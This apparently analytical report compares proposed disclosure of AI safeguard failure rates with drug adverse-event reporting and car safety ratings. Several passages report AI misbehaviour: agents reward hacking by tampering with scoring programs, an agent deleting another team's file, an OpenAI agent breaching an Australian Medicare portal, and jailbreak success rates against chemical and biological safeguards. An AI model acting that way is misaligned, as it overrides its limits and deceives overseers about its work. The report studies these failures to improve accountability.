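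Safeguards also change while a model keeps the same name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that researchers regularly find new ways around safeguards, and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to respond to new findings and retests its models on jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The success rate of a known attack may therefore fall close to zero soon after someone reports it, while a new universal jailbreak can make a low measured failure rate obsolete in a day.

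An annual or even quarterly report could easily describe safeguards that no longer exist. Each figure would need a date, the exact version of the model and its safeguards, and the attacker's budget. The developer would also have to repeat the test after major changes. Cost need not be a serious obstacle, at least for automated tests. Judging by FAR.AI's prices, it spent less than $9,000 running its random templates against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined.

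## What drug adverse-event reporting shows

For decades, American drug companies have had to report harm from medicines already on sale. These reports have revealed previously unknown dangers, but they have never provided a failure rate, because each one describes a single event. Regulators had to get rates from clinical trials and insurance records instead.

### What makers must report

*§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the reporting duty. The duty covers any harmful event associated with a drug's use, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it, as well as cases in which the drug failed to work.

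A drug company's deadline for reporting an adverse event depends on whether the event is serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, so the death of liver tissue would count if the label listed only raised liver enzymes. When an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about it, and then investigate. The company sends its other reports every quarter for three years after the drug's approval, and once a year after that. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company does not comply.

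California's deadline for AI developers is also 15 days, but the FDA's rule covers far more events, since one patient's hospital stay is enough. A drug company can file a report without admitting that its drug caused the harm, which removes one reason to stay silent. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that companies filed fewer than 10% of these reports after the deadline, though they were more likely to be late when the patient had died.

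Doctors and patients don't have to report adverse events. Suranjan De of the FDA explains in *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)* that they may report either directly to the agency or to the drug's maker, which must pass the information on. By March 2022 the FDA's drug database held more than 24 million reports, and over two million more were arriving each year. In March 2026 the FDA began merging this database with those for vaccines, medical devices and other products. The combined system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

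Anyone can search the FDA's adverse-event database, but the agency warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The FDA has not verified the reports, many are duplicates, and some lack necessary information. The database also doesn't record how many people took each drug without harm.

### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had searched intensively for drug reactions, so it was possible to calculate what share had never reached a reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. In the hospital studies that measured them separately, a median of 95% went unreported.

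If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. At 82% it is about six times, and at 98% it is 50 times. A regulator therefore cannot work out the true number by multiplying the reports by a standard factor.

Later research suggests that the correction would have to vary by drug and reaction. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared the reports in the FDA's database with the number of cases expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the database contained between 0.01% and 44% of the expected cases, depending on the drug and the reaction. For some other drugs the figure exceeded 100%, which could mean that the database contained duplicates, that the drugs had not caused all the events, or that the expected number was too low.

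Even a dramatic drug reaction can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition, usually caused by a drug, in which the skin blisters and peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme.

Publicity also changes how many cases people report. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, estimated how many American statin users had been hospitalized with severe muscle breakdown. The FDA had received reports of about 5% of these cases for atorvastatin and 31% for cerivastatin. If the two drugs had harmed equal numbers of people, cerivastatin would have appeared six times as dangerous. Part of the difference came from a letter warning doctors about cerivastatin. After the letter, the share of cerivastatin cases reported to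 the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0%.

News coverage can have a much larger effect. In France, 84% of reports about the Mirena contraceptive coil over 22 years arrived in the 12 weeks after media attention peaked in May 2017. Before the peak, about three-quarters of reports came from health professionals, and afterwards almost all came from patients. Those patients may well have been describing real problems, but the surge did not show that the coil had become more dangerous.

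A rise in reports often has several possible explanations. Reports of hair loss among users of the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide jumped around the time the FDA flagged the problem in 2023, and *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* cannot rule out media attention as the cause. The number of people taking these drugs was also growing quickly. A count of complaints about chatbots would have the same weakness. After a widely reported suicide, people would probably file more complaints about the chatbot involved than about a competitor with the same failure rate.

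### Finding a signal without a denominator

The FDA's database is still useful, because analysts can compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all the others. Suppose that a particular reaction appears in 20 of 1,000 reports for one drug and in 100 of 50,000 reports for every other drug:

| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | 20 | 980 |
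| All other drugs | 100 | 49,900 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two columns:

(20 ÷ 100) ÷ (980 ÷ 49,900) ≈ 10

The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 17, and this example easily passes the usual test for a signal. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give that test as an interval wholly above 1 and at least three to five reports.

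A reporting odds ratio of 10 is good evidence that the reaction takes up an unusually large share of this drug's reports. It does not prove that the drug causes the reaction, since the illness that the drug treats might cause it instead, or doctors might have been watching for it. The ratio also does not give the number of reports per user. It would be 10 whether 10,000 people took the drug, in which case 20 reports amount to one per 500 users, or ten million did, in which case they amount to one per 500,000.

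The ratio can also change while patients' risk stays the same. If news coverage produced another 1,000 reports about this drug, all describing other complaints, the ratio would fall from about 10 to 5. *Spontaneous reporting of adverse-drug reactions as an outlet for patient dismay* raises a similar concern about the French thyroid medicine Levothyrox, whose users filed so many reports that other real signals may have become harder to detect.

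Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a first screen, after which clinicians should read the individual reports. They think the method works best for rare, serious reactions that drugs are known to cause, and they criticise researchers who use it to estimate risks or rank drugs. A regulator could screen complaints about chatbots in the same way. If an unusually large share of the complaints about one companion app concerned eating disorders, the regulator would have good reason to examine the app, but could not conclude from this that it failed more often than others.

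### What the Vioxx reports missed

Individual reports are least useful when a drug makes a common illness more common. Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, as Vioxx in 1999. Many people with arthritis are old enough to be at risk of heart attacks anyway, so when a patient taking Vioxx had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

A trial called VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide, gives the results that FDA advisers discussed in February 2001. Twenty of the 4,047 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four of the 4,029 on naproxen, or about 0.5% and 0.1%. Most doctors with 100 such patients would have seen no heart attacks on either drug, so only someone who could count all the patients could see the fivefold difference.

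VIGOR had a denominator, the number of patients taking each drug, but no placebo group, so it could not rule out Merck's argument that naproxen might have protected patients' hearts. A later placebo-controlled trial, APPROVe, found about twice the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients taking rofecoxib, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Mechanisms Leading to Increased Cardiovascular Risks Unclear*. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

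The danger could have come to light sooner. In Senate testimony, the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) traced the concern inside Merck to November 1996, before the drug was on sale. By mid-2001, the company's placebo-controlled trials, taken together, pointed to a higher risk. The FDA had the VIGOR figures for more than three years before the withdrawal. At a hearing in November 2004, Senate Finance Committee chairman Charles Grassley said it looked as though the agency had let Merck manipulate it over changes to the drug's label. A regulator can receive a failure rate and not act on it, which supports those who want the law to specify what happens when a rate is too high.

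### How Sentinel added the denominators

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to develop a way of looking for harm without waiting for reports. The result was Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that keep their own patients' records. The FDA sends each of them the same query. They count how many patients received a drug, how long they took it and how many later had, say, a heart attack, and they return the totals. The FDA can then calculate a rate:

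rate = number of patients harmed ÷ total years that patients spent on the drug

Researchers had already tried the approach. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) used historical claims data from nine health plans to test whether insurers' records could reveal a drug's harms in near real time.

Sentinel's data alone still cannot prove that a drug caused a harm, because doctors may give the drug to patients who were already at higher risk. The data also miss harms for which nobody seeks treatment. The Sentinel Initiative describes its data as a complement to trials and adverse-event reports.

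A company that runs its own chatbot could calculate the denominator for a failure rate much more easily than a drug maker can. Drug makers depend on reports because they do not see what happens when people take their pills, but a chatbot developer's logs contain both the bad replies and the conversations that went well. A rule that required only incident reports from chatbot developers would reproduce the drug system's main weakness, the missing denominator, even though developers have the data to supply it. Unlike Sentinel, developers have little data on health outcomes, because they can rarely tell what happened to a person after the conversation ended.

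### Drug labels and contraceptives

The closest thing in medicine to a residual failure rate is the side-effect data on a drug's label. The clinical trials section of an American label usually has a table showing what percentage of patients had each common side effect on the drug and on a placebo. If 12% of patients taking the drug had headaches and 10% of those taking the placebo did, the drug probably accounts for about two of the 12 percentage points.

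Labels must also state that rates from different drugs' trials can't be directly compared and may differ from rates in practice. OpenAI gives very similar warnings about its hard tests. A separate heading covers reactions that people voluntarily reported after the drug went on sale, with a statement that it isn't always possible to estimate their frequency reliably. This lets readers distinguish measured rates from voluntary reports.

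Contraceptives come even closer, because the published figures measure how often the product fails to do its job. They also distinguish between perfect use, meaning correct use every time, and typical use, which includes forgotten pills and condoms put on too late. Common American estimates of the share of women who become pregnant in the first year are:

| Method | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
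| Pill | 0.3% | 7% |
| Male condom | 2% | 13% |
| Implant | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With perfect use, the pill and the implant look almost equally effective. In practice, the pill fails about 70 times as often because users have to remember to take it.

An AI developer could also report separate failure rates for perfect and typical use. Perfect use would mean a product with every recommended safeguard switched on, while typical use would include the businesses that build on the model and leave some safeguards out. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 with and without its consumer site's system prompt give some indication of how far apart the two rates could be. A developer that published only the perfect-use rate would omit failures that result from missing safeguards, just as the perfect-use rate for the pill omits pregnancies that result from missed doses.

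Researchers report the risk of contraceptive failure over a year because the rate for each sexual act would be tiny and hard to interpret. For chatbots, too, an annual risk would be much closer to what a parent wants to know than a rate per conversation. If a chatbot mishandled one in 1,000 conversations about self-harm, a user who had 100 such conversations in a year would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one bad response, assuming the failures were independent.

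### Incident reports for AI

Incident reports can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied how nine American industries collect these reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few of the systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people are less willing to report if they expect a fine.

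Aviation separates mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots and other staff can also report problems voluntarily to NASA, which removes their names and does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use these voluntary reports for enforcement. NASA has received more than two million of them since 1975. When the rail regulator copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be reluctant to take part, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details.

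Under-reporting is not inevitable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the regulator. In the median study reviewed by Hazell and Shakir, only about 6% of drug reactions were reported. Bird strikes are easy to recognise, and aviation staff have clear channels for reporting them. Among AI failures, an agent breaking into another organisation's computers is more like a bird strike. But a subtly harmful reply to someone in despair will often go unreported, like a drug reaction, because the user doesn't recognise it as a failure.

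The wording of a reporting duty also matters. Some American states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. An AI equivalent would be a harmful answer that a classifier stopped after the model had begun to write it. Developers can count these automatically, and a rise would be an early warning that the model's own refusals were weakening.

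OpenAI has begun to publish incidents. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, and OpenAI's detection methods will have missed some incidents. The cluster in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse then, that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly, or that it was still investigating later cases.

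In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI had known about the breach in June, the government would have learned of it much sooner under a deadline like the FDA's. But the FDA's deadline runs from the day the company receives the information, so it would not help with a breach the company has not noticed.

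### Attackers and changing products

People deliberately try to defeat chatbots' safeguards, but nobody tries to make a blood-pressure pill fail. Antibiotics are a partial exception because bacteria evolve resistance to them, but bacteria cannot look up which antibiotic is weakest, as attackers can with chatbots. Attackers who succeed in getting help with a weapon have every reason not to report it, so voluntary reports of deliberate misuse would come mostly from researchers. The number of reports would then depend on how many researchers were looking and what the developer paid them.

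Drugs also change far more slowly than chatbots. A pill contains the same active ingredient for as long as it is on sale, so the results of a three-year trial can still apply to what patients are taking when it ends. A chatbot's developer may alter its safeguards within weeks and replace the model within months, so the version tested in a trial as long as APPROVe would probably be gone before the results arrived.

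Incident reports for AI would therefore need to identify the exact version of the system, just as attack test results do. Under its rule, the FDA similarly asks companies for a drug's lot number so that investigators can trace a bad batch. A database that listed incidents only under the name "ChatGPT" would combine the failures of many systems, some of which the developer had already repaired.

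## What vehicle safety ratings and crash reporting show

Car buyers can use public safety ratings to compare products before anyone gets hurt, while patients and chatbot users largely lack such ratings. Outside bodies produce the ratings by crash-testing new cars, rather than relying on makers to report their own failures. Companies that run automated vehicles must report their crashes, but these reports, like those about drugs, omit how much the product was used, so they can't establish a failure rate alone.

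### How a car earns its stars

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the New Car Assessment Program. It buys new cars and has laboratories crash them in fixed ways, such as head-on into a rigid barrier at 35 mph. Dummies record the forces on the head, neck, chest and legs. NHTSA turns each measurement into a probability of serious injury and combines them:

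combined risk = 1 − (1 − head risk)(1 − neck risk)(1 − chest risk)(1 − leg risk)

If the four risks are 2%, 3%, 3% and 1%, the combined risk is about 8.7%. NHTSA divides this by 15%, a baseline meant to represent an average car, which gives 0.58. A result below 0.67 earns five stars, and one between 1 and 1.33 earns three. The overall rating also covers side crashes and rollovers. Since 2007, carmakers have had to print the stars on each new car's price label, where buyers see them before they choose.

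The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has published safety ratings since 1997. It now scores cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American car insurers, grades cars separately on each test as good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

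All three bodies publish their procedures in advance and apply the same ones to every maker. None bases its grades on how often people die in a company's cars. A star rating is closest to a hard-test rate from an independent evaluator, because it describes how well a car protects a dummy in a crash the tester chose.

Euro NCAP uses carmakers' own figures in one test, which measures what happens when a pedestrian's head hits the front of a car. The carmaker predicts a score for each point on a grid, and Euro NCAP tests a random selection of those points. It then multiplies the whole prediction by the ratio of measured to predicted scores, so a carmaker that overstates its scores loses points across the entire grid.

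### Whether better-rated cars protect people

Safer cars may attract more careful drivers, so a simple comparison of injury rates could credit the car with the driver's caution. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, avoided much of this problem by studying Swedish crashes between two cars, in which both drivers go through the same collision. The method compares injuries in the rated cars with injuries in the cars they hit:

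relative risk = (both drivers injured + only the rated car's driver injured) ÷ (both drivers injured + only the other driver injured)

If 100 crashes injured both drivers, 150 injured only the driver of the rated car and 200 injured only the other driver, the relative risk would be 250 ÷ 300, or 0.83. A heavier car has an advantage in any collision, so researchers using this method also need to adjust for weight.

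Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating when measured by severe and fatal injuries, but found no significant difference in minor injuries. In later Swedish data, five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than two-star cars, a 23% lower risk of fatal or serious injury and a 68% lower risk of death (plus or minus 32 percentage points). It makes sense that the gap grows with severity, because the tests concentrate on injuries that kill or disable people.

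*Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* cites an analysis of fatal head-on crashes in the United States from 1978 to 1992, which also linked high ratings to a lower risk of death for drivers. In 2011, IIHS researchers found that drivers of vehicles with a good side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

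The main exception is a British study, *An evaluation of the EuroNCAP crash test safety ratings* (2007), which compared the score for each region of the body with injuries to that region in crashes from 1996 to 2005. Seat-belt use, the relative weight of the vehicles and crash severity all mattered, but the Euro NCAP score made no significant difference except for injuries to the pelvis and upper legs in frontal crashes. Scores for single body regions are a finer measure than overall stars, so the British result doesn't directly contradict the Swedish ones, but it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the scores for individual regions.

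Crash data also provide some support for the pedestrian scores. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues studied Swedish crashes from 2003 to 2010 and found that pedestrians hit by medium-scoring cars had less severe injuries than those hit by low-scoring cars. They could not study high-scoring cars because too few had hit pedestrians.

Together, these studies are better evidence than anyone has for an AI safety score, because nobody has shown that people who use chatbots with better safety test scores come to less harm.

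### Whether ratings moved makers or buyers

Carmakers designed for the tests. The best small cars in Euro NCAP's first round in 1997 earned three stars. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five, and many now do. The ratings probably don't explain all of this improvement, because European law began requiring tougher crash tests in 1998 and safety technology was improving anyway.

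There is less evidence that ratings influence buyers. The best-known case is the Rover 100, a small British car that earned one star in Euro NCAP's first round. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year. But the design dated from 1980 and was near the end of its life, so the rating may only have hastened Rover's decision to drop it. Carmakers advertise their stars, which suggests they think buyers care, though they may also be guarding against bad publicity. A rating can improve products even if few customers look it up, as long as makers expect a bad one to hurt them.

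### When nearly every car gets top marks

By the mid-2000s, more than nine in ten cars earned four or five stars in NHTSA's frontal test. The high ratings were good news for drivers but gave buyers little help in choosing between cars. For the 2011 model year, NHTSA introduced a harder rating system that added a side crash into a pole, a smaller female dummy and an overall rating. Only two of the first 34 vehicles rated under it earned five stars overall.

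IIHS had the same problem once most models earned good ratings in its older frontal test, in which a large part of the car's front hits a barrier. In 2012 it added the small overlap test. Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add “Small Overlap” Crash Test for Passenger Side* describes how 25% of the front end has to absorb all the energy of a 40 mph impact, as when a car clips a pole or a tree. The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three earned a good or acceptable rating. In 2021 IIHS introduced a side test with a heavier and faster barrier. The first 20 small SUVs tested had all earned good ratings in the old side test, but only one did in the new test.

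A car's rating can therefore fall while the car stays much the same. The Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005 and none in 2017. Euro NCAP dates its ratings for this reason, and buyers should not compare stars from different years. OpenAI and Anthropic also replace tests that have become too easy, but each decides when to do so and what the new test contains. Euro NCAP is an outside body and changes its tests for every carmaker at once, so ratings from the same year remain comparable.

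### Building to the test

The first small overlap test struck only the driver's side. By 2014, IIHS was wondering whether automakers had neglected the passenger side. It told Mays, a journalist at Cars.com, that it might choose a side at random, as it already did in its roof strength test, so that automakers would have to reinforce both.

IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists three of the others as acceptable, two as marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, as poor. The gap mattered because more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, by IIHS's count.

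IIHS made the passenger-side test official in 2017. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that two of the first 13 cars were rated marginal and one acceptable, leaving ten rated good. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) adds that none had serious structural weaknesses on the passenger's side, and that the most urgent remaining work was on airbags and seat belts. Those were midsize cars, so they compare only loosely with the small SUVs in the original study. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings in a later round, up from one of seven in the original study. The models differed and the samples are small, but makers do seem to have strengthened the passenger side once IIHS began rating it.

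The makers of those SUVs had not lied to anyone, and drivers got real protection. Volkswagen, by contrast, cheated on emissions tests. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and journey length. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected diesel cars sold in America to be cleaner than European ones because American limits were stricter. To show this, it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third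 car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat emissions tests.

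The engineers needed measurements from normal use to catch Volkswagen, because its software would have detected every additional laboratory test of the same kind. For the SUVs, IIHS only needed to change the test in a way that makers had not prepared for.

### Automated vehicles and the missing miles

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes if the vehicle's automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers both vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles that steer and brake while a human supervises.

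NHTSA published the first data in June 2022. Makers of driver-assistance systems had reported 392 crashes in a little over ten months, and 273, or 70%, involved Teslas. This doesn't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had far more cars with such a system on the road than most of its competitors. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while many other makers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the distance driven.

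An amendment that took effect in June 2025 loosened the order. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. For self-driving vehicles, they report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000. Makers of driver-assistance systems no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle needed towing. Reported crashes will therefore fall after the change even if the vehicles crash as often as before.

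Companies can also leave the most important facts out of their reports. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, which NHTSA could demand because the order legally required full reports.

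Under rules that date from 2014, California requires companies that test automated vehicles there to report each year how many miles they drove and how often the system disengaged, meaning that it failed or that the safety driver had to take over. Newspapers have used the resulting figure, miles per disengagement, to rank companies. The Chinese company Baidu went from one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 to one every 18,050 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company. Few people in the industry believed that Baidu had become the leader, since it had driven only about 108,000 miles that year and recorded six disengagements.

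Waymo and Cruise both criticised the disengagement rate. It is a poor measure of safety because companies control too much of both its numerator and its denominator. They drive on different roads and have some freedom to decide which takeovers count. A company can improve its rate by testing on quiet streets or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, and the second method makes testing more dangerous. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the reports with more specific ones about system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.

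Waymo's own crash figures are more informative. The company publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human driver, so anyone can calculate a crash rate from the crashes it reports to NHTSA. Its researchers found that over the first 7.1 million of these miles, the cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's rate was about 80% lower, though it was based on only about four Waymo crashes. By January 2025 the total had reached 56.7 million miles, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 85% lower than for human drivers.

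The rate for human drivers is harder to measure because police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers adjusted it upwards to account for unreported injuries. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoided some of this problem by using liability claims instead. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Company researchers took part in both studies, but both sources of data show that the cars injure fewer people.

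Deaths are too rare for the same treatment. There is about one death for every 100 million miles driven in the US. RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The same arithmetic limits what a safeguard test can rule out when none of the attacks succeed.

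Chatbot developers could publish the number of conversations, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive, but they have no single baseline like the human driver. Readers can judge a rate of 0.6 injury crashes per million miles by comparing it with the rate for human drivers, because people would otherwise have made the same journeys in ordinary cars. Someone who confides in a chatbot might otherwise have called a crisis line, searched the web or told nobody. A chatbot whose safeguards fail 1% of the time could be better than some of those alternatives and worse than others.

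### Grades for AI models

In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI and chip companies, released AILuminate, the closest AI equivalent of a star rating. MLCommons president Peter Mattson said that AI models, like cars and planes, need industry-standard tests, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). AILuminate sends a model thousands of prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, including suicide, weapons and defamation. Other models then judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons provides 12,000 practice prompts in each language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test.

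The grade depends on how a model's rate of unsafe replies compares with a reference rate, which is the worse of the rates for the two best small open-weight models. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a model earns "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference, "Very Good" if it is below half, and "Poor" if it is more than three times the reference. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, fewer than 0.1% unsafe replies. The reference should improve as small models do, so the other grades get harder to earn even without a redesign like NHTSA's.

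Of the 15 systems from 2024 on the published list, four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two models from the French company Mistral are listed both with and without a moderation filter. Both earned Fair without it and Good with it, so a buyer could see the effect of that safeguard. All of these systems are now well out of date.

Relative grades don't show how often a model fails. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, "Good" covers unsafe reply rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so a model that fails on one prompt in five can still earn it. Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack than for ordinary safety, and none scored better than Good. The results show how common the weakness is, but they don't help anyone choose a model because MLCommons withheld the systems' names. Both tests use single artificial prompts, so neither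 covers long conversations.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026, names the current models it covers and gives percentages instead of grades on 17 benchmarks. The result that drew the most attention was on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

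In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times and that the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. This is precise enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9%, but not to distinguish it confidently from Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%.

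Cheating of this kind is not a failure to block a harmful request. The tracker's tests of chemical and biological safeguards come closer to that, since they measure the chance that a jailbreak succeeds on a single attempt:

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
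| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These three models rank in the same order on all three tests, but rankings across the tracker vary by test. Some of Google's newest models, for instance, were among the strongest on hidden instructions. Creating a single star rating would require deciding how much each kind of failure matters, and a school and a software company would reasonably weigh them differently.

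Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of its income comes from the companies it ranks. IIHS has less of a conflict of interest, because the insurers that fund it save money when cars protect people better.

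## How disclosed rates can be gamed and who could check them

A developer that had to report its own failure rate might choose the test, the grader and the sample itself, whereas outside bodies choose the crash tests behind a car's safety rating. Steven Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes his warning alongside the subtitle of OpenAI's October 2025 post on users in distress. The subtitle advertised a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards.

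A legal duty to publish would stop a company from withholding a bad figure, but the company could still improve the figure without making its product safer. Several of the methods below have already affected AI companies' figures or assessments, mostly by accident or openly. Nobody has yet shown that a developer used one deliberately to mislead the public about its safeguards.

### Easy tests and narrow definitions

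The simplest way to make a disclosed failure rate look low is to choose an easy test. Developers publish flattering scores from tests that their newest models pass almost perfectly, or from attacks written to beat older models. OpenAI and Anthropic described these limitations themselves, so the scores are evidence that easy tests are common, but not that the companies chose them to hide failures.

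A developer can also take a fair test many times and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and nobody has shown a developer doing the same with a safety test, but the practice would make a published failure rate too low. Suppose 27 versions of a model each fail 5% of the time, and the developer tests each on 1,000 cases. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the lowest will typically be about two standard deviations below the true rate. The developer could then publish a failure rate of around 3.6% without making a false statement about any test.

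A company could also lower its failure rate by narrowing the definition of failure. If it stopped counting replies that omit a crisis line and counted only those that encourage suicide, the rate would fall sharply while the chatbot stayed the same. This is only a possibility for safeguard failure rates, but companies have rewritten related standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for models that could help to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. This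 shows how a product can come to pass a standard because the standard changed, though it isn't a case of a gamed failure rate, since Anthropic announced the change and the threshold concerns what a model can do.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible revision from a company backing away from its commitments unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

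### Training on the test and changing the grader

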